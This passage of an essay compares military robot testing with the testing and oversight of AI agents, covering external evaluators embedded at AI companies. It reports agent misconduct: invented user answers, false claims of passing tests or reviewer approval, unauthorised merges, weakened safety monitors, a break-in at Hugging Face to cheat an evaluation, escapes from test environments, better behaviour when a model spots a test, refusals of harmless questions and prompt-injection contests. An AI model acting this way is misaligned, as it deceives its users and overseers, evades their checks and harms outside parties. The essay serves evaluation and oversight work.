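Testers therefore need both repeated runs and variants. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused few errors. A tester who had only those three could have repeated them many times without discovering the problem.

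Strict scoring can also widen the gap between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind when Kelly and colleagues required consistency. Refusals to answer harmless questions explain 4.4 points of the larger gap. On the same strict measure, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 81 percent at high reasoning effort and 63 percent at low effort, so a company that tests an agent at high effort but sells it at low effort has not tested the version its customers will use.

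These results do not predict how often an agent will fail in ordinary work. Each question was included because at least one model had failed it, so the set is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions. People got 91 percent of the original questions right. Each person answered a question only once, so nobody knows how consistent a person would be over 16 answers. A longer task gives an agent more chances to make errors, but also more chances to notice and correct them.

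### Broken tools and missing permissions

A robot's behavior when its link fails often decides whether the crew gets it back. The equivalent test for a software agent is to remove a connection, tool or permission halfway through a task and score what the agent does next.

In one real session, a coding agent was supposed to interview its user about a planned product and record the answers for other agents to follow. The interview tool was broken, and all sixteen questions came back unanswered. The agent made up an answer to each one, wrote them into a file as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user, confused, then asked where the answers had come from.

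The case appears in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions. The study measured two kinds of misconduct but didn't track broken tools specifically, so this one case can't show how often agents respond this way. A dedicated test could measure that rate and would take few resources to run. The table gives examples of what to score.

| Interruption | Acceptable response | Failure |
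|---|---|---|
| A tool returns nothing | Try again, then report the gap | Invent the missing result |
| A password expires | Save the work and list what is unfinished | Search for somebody else's password |
| The reviewer is unavailable | Wait | Publish the change without approval |
| The connection drops during a database update | Undo the update, or resume from a saved point | Leave half the records changed |

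The last row shows that stopping is not always safe for software agents, just as it is not always safe for robots. An agent that stops halfway through an update may leave a database in a worse state than before, so designers have to choose the lost-link behaviour for each kind of task.

The second and third rows have no equivalent among the robots. A stranded Termit cannot find another control link, but an agent may well find another password or a way around a blocked check. Testers should score either workaround as a failure even if the agent completes the task, since the agent presumably lacked permission for a reason.

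Agents already get around checks in ordinary use. In 1.9 percent of sessions from SWE-chat, the public dataset that supplied part of the sample, the study found severe cases of agents weakening review or monitoring without permission. Some agents merged code into the main version of a program without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. An AI judge flagged the cases using a written rubric, and a second model then argued against each severe finding. This second step should have removed many false alarms, but it would not have caught cases that the first judge missed.

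### Operators, rescues and the agent's own report

The Patriot's designers assumed that crews would catch the software's errors, and nobody tested the assumption. Tests of a software agent should therefore include the people who will use it, working under their usual deadlines and with the training they will actually receive.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks in the six months before its publication in September. If researchers and agents together completed 60 of 100 such tasks, the agents would have completed fewer than 30 without help. OpenAI's researchers are also unusually expert users, and an accountant supervising the same agent might not notice when it needed help.

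A good log would record separately whether the task was completed and whether the agent completed it alone. If a person had to rescue the agent, the task would still count as completed, but not as completed alone. The log also needs the reason for each intervention, because a user may step in only because she has changed her mind about a colour scheme, not because the agent needed help.

The coding-session study is similarly strict about false statements. If an agent reports that everything works and corrects itself three messages later, the first claim still counts as false. This is reasonable because the user may have acted on the claim before the correction.

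Software agents often write the reports on their own work, and those reports can be false. Robots never posed this problem, because an operator can usually see that the robot is in a ditch, or at least that the picture has frozen. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of SWE-chat sessions. In one pattern, the agent claims that tests passed when the record shows that it never ran them. A tester has to compare the agent's summary with the record of its actions, and should also check whether typical users would have noticed the difference.

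### The number of attempts

Ukrainian units publish successes without the number of missions they attempted, while collections of AI incidents list failures without the number of sessions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its instructions and deceived someone. These cases are valuable evidence of how agents misbehave, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because they could come from thousands of sessions or billions.

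The coding-session study can give a rate because it counted the sessions. At that rate, 1.9 percent, a million sessions like those in SWE-chat would include about 19,000 severe cases of weakened review. The study can't rank the models, because each one handled a different, non-random set of sessions.

Contests between agents and human attackers show how misleading a percentage can be without this number. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, describes a contest on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people tried to make 50 agents break their rules. The summary gives an attack success rate of 100 percent, but also one violation for every 25 chats. Both can be true only if the first figure means that every agent broke eventually. The contest produced 60,000 violations, so the attackers must have needed roughly:

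60,000 × 25 = 1.5 million chats

In a later contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Gray Swan reported in March 2026 that every model was successfully attacked at least once. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but its contests pit models against adaptive opponents, which the Uran-9 and the Patriot never faced in tests. Zou argues that fixed lists of attacks create a false sense of security. Between 15 and 50 percent of successful attacks also worked on other models, so switching suppliers gives only limited protection.

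### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Software is far cheaper to test than robots. Kelly and colleagues collected 58,752 answers, far more trials than any army could stage with a robot and enough for testers to measure fairly rare failures directly. Long tasks are more expensive. By October, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices, so thousands of day-long trials would still cost millions of dollars.

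Copies of a program are also identical, while robots always differ slightly. A fault found in one copy is present in all of them, and a company can repair them all in an afternoon. But an update can spread a new fault just as quickly, so the company has to repeat its tests after each one. A repair also can't undo what the agent has already done, such as stealing a private database.

The most serious difference is that a model may recognise a test. Being on a test range did not change how the Uran-9 drove. People at the companies tuned the robots for the Army's competition in Bavaria. But a language model can pick up signs of a test from the wording of a task or an unnaturally empty computer system, and behave better than it would elsewhere, without any engineer intending it. Apollo Research, a British group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*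 (2026) that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of tests and oversight affects how models behave.

Test recognition undermines the advantage of being able to run many trials. The usual way to estimate a failure rate from trials without a failure requires the trials to resemble real use. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, 3,000 perfect results may be almost no evidence of how it behaves with customers, and another 3,000 won't help. Testers can make their tasks more realistic or check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized the test. They can also study real sessions, as the coding study did partly to avoid this problem, but failures in those sessions can harm real users.

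Tests themselves can cause harm. In July 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on an evaluation. A robot at Fort Irwin could at worst have hit something on the range, but an agent with an internet connection can reach systems outside the test. Testers therefore need a secure, isolated environment, which may be harder to maintain as tests become more realistic.

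### Learning from use, or evidence before release

Ukraine sends robots to the front with known faults and improves them as they fail. Many software companies work in much the same way, with good reason. Users bring tasks that no tester imagined, and a model can behave in their sessions in ways it would not in a test. Delay can also do harm, because soldiers have to carry ammunition themselves while engineers perfect a supply robot.

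The opposing view is that people should not have to suffer the failures a developer learns from. Ukrainian soldiers accept a bad robot because the alternative is usually worse for them, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation. Developers also can't learn from a failure in use until someone notices it, which can take a long time if the agent wrote a confident summary or the victim is outside the company.

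Which of the two approaches suits an agent depends on how much harm a failure would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how soon someone would notice.

| Failure | Cost | Can people undo it? | Would they notice? | Reasonable approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply robot stuck in mud | A robot and a late delivery | Usually | At once | Learn from use |
| Coding agent writes a faulty draft | An hour or two | Yes | Usually, if someone reviews it | Learn from use |
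| Agent deletes customer records | High | Only with a backup | Probably soon | Test first, then give it limited permissions |
| Agent leaks private data | High | No | Perhaps never | Strong evidence first |
| Agent weakens a safety monitor | Depends on what the monitor then misses | Yes, once found | Poor odds | Strong evidence first |
| Turret's software selects the wrong person | A life | No | Perhaps never | Strong evidence first |

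A weakened monitor matters more than its modest immediate harm suggests, because developers rely on monitors to find the failures they learn from once agents are in use. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported on 20 October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

A developer can commit to a standard before seeing the results, let outsiders check whether the agent meets it, and keep the agent's permissions narrow if it doesn't. A standard chosen afterwards is much less useful, as the "100% successful" verdict on the Army's first robot experiment showed. Calling this approach "proof before release" would be too strong, because no number of trials can prove that a failure is impossible, especially if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

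The evidence may also be needed before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks may come from agents that a company uses internally long before public release. This argument seems right, and it implies that the evidence should come before an agent gets a powerful permission, whether its first users are employees or the public.

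In response to the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also tightened its research environments and extended its monitoring. In August it placed further security restrictions on its model Astra. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training that OpenAI analysed fell by 59 percent, but allocation to other models rose and offset about 85 percent of the drop. Because most of the work had moved to other models, testers would have needed to examine those models too.

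OpenAI says that automated research could help make AI safe and defend against dangerous agents. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at about the same time, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. The table is compatible with both speed and caution, since a company could let agents draft code freely while slowing down work that gives them control over training or security.

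### Staged release and incident reports

A staged release is meant to provide the benefits of real use while limiting the damage. An agent might start by reading files and suggesting changes. After enough sessions, it could edit a separate copy of the program, and later make changes that people can easily reverse. It would get access to live customer data last. At each stage, the developer would start with a small number of users.

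The developer should decide in advance how many sessions each stage needs and which failures would halt it. Without a stated condition for moving on, cautious managers may keep a sound agent at the first stage indefinitely, as commanders did with SWORDS. Small stages can also miss failures that appear in wider use. Early users tend to be enthusiasts who watch the agent closely, and attackers may ignore it until millions of people use it. A severe failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions will probably not appear in the first thousand.

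Every stage depends on honest incident reports, and the public record of agent incidents is clearly incomplete. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents had escaped from testing environments in at least 80 incidents. That is nearly twice the number in METR's catalogue, which covers agents from many developers. The lawsuit and the catalogue use different definitions, and some of the 80 incidents may have been minor, but the public probably didn't know about most of them.

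A useful report would include what the user asked for, which permissions the agent had, what it did, and how long it took anyone to notice. Developers should also report near misses that a person stopped, for the same reason that armies should count workarounds. They should give the number of sessions in the reporting period too, because a company that looks harder for incidents will find more and could otherwise appear the most dangerous.

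### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders need access to such records to check them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators would see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees now work at Anthropic. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports, but EconoTimes'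 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made the limits clear. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could at least disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, information the US Army did not provide after SWORDS, but they still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

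Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks they shouldn't. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Those are fair criticisms of the arrangement as a substitute for regulation, but METR's openness about the redactions suggests it is not simply protecting its host. The cuts at DOT&E showed that official status doesn't guarantee an effective check either.

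OpenAI's programme is more restricted. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control during training, testing or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed.

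The terms do not match Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the access falls short.

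Conversations with staff are worth negotiating for. The best public account of the Uran-9 came from an insider, Anisimov, and an engineer at an AI company may likewise know which test everyone ignores. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what it learns from such conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

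Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published unusually detailed terms for its work with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. This restriction is serious because an internal agent carried out the Hugging Face attack. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has influence over the company, will receive the full findings.

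Six weeks or four months is also short for systems that change so quickly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising serious concerns. METR had already designed its Frontier Risk Report to examine companies at regular intervals instead of waiting for each new model. Regular reports would make it harder for a company to choose a favourable time for an inspection.

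*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also ask for time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use. But the evaluators' report should describe the agent as they found it, what the company changed, and whether anyone retested it. Otherwise outsiders can check the fixes no better than they could check the repairs to the Uran-9.

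More access will not fix a weak test. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Transluce plans to publish a list of the access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how each refusal affected Transluce's conclusions. Armies could do the same for their robots with little effort by listing the missions that evaluators asked to see and the ones they never saw.
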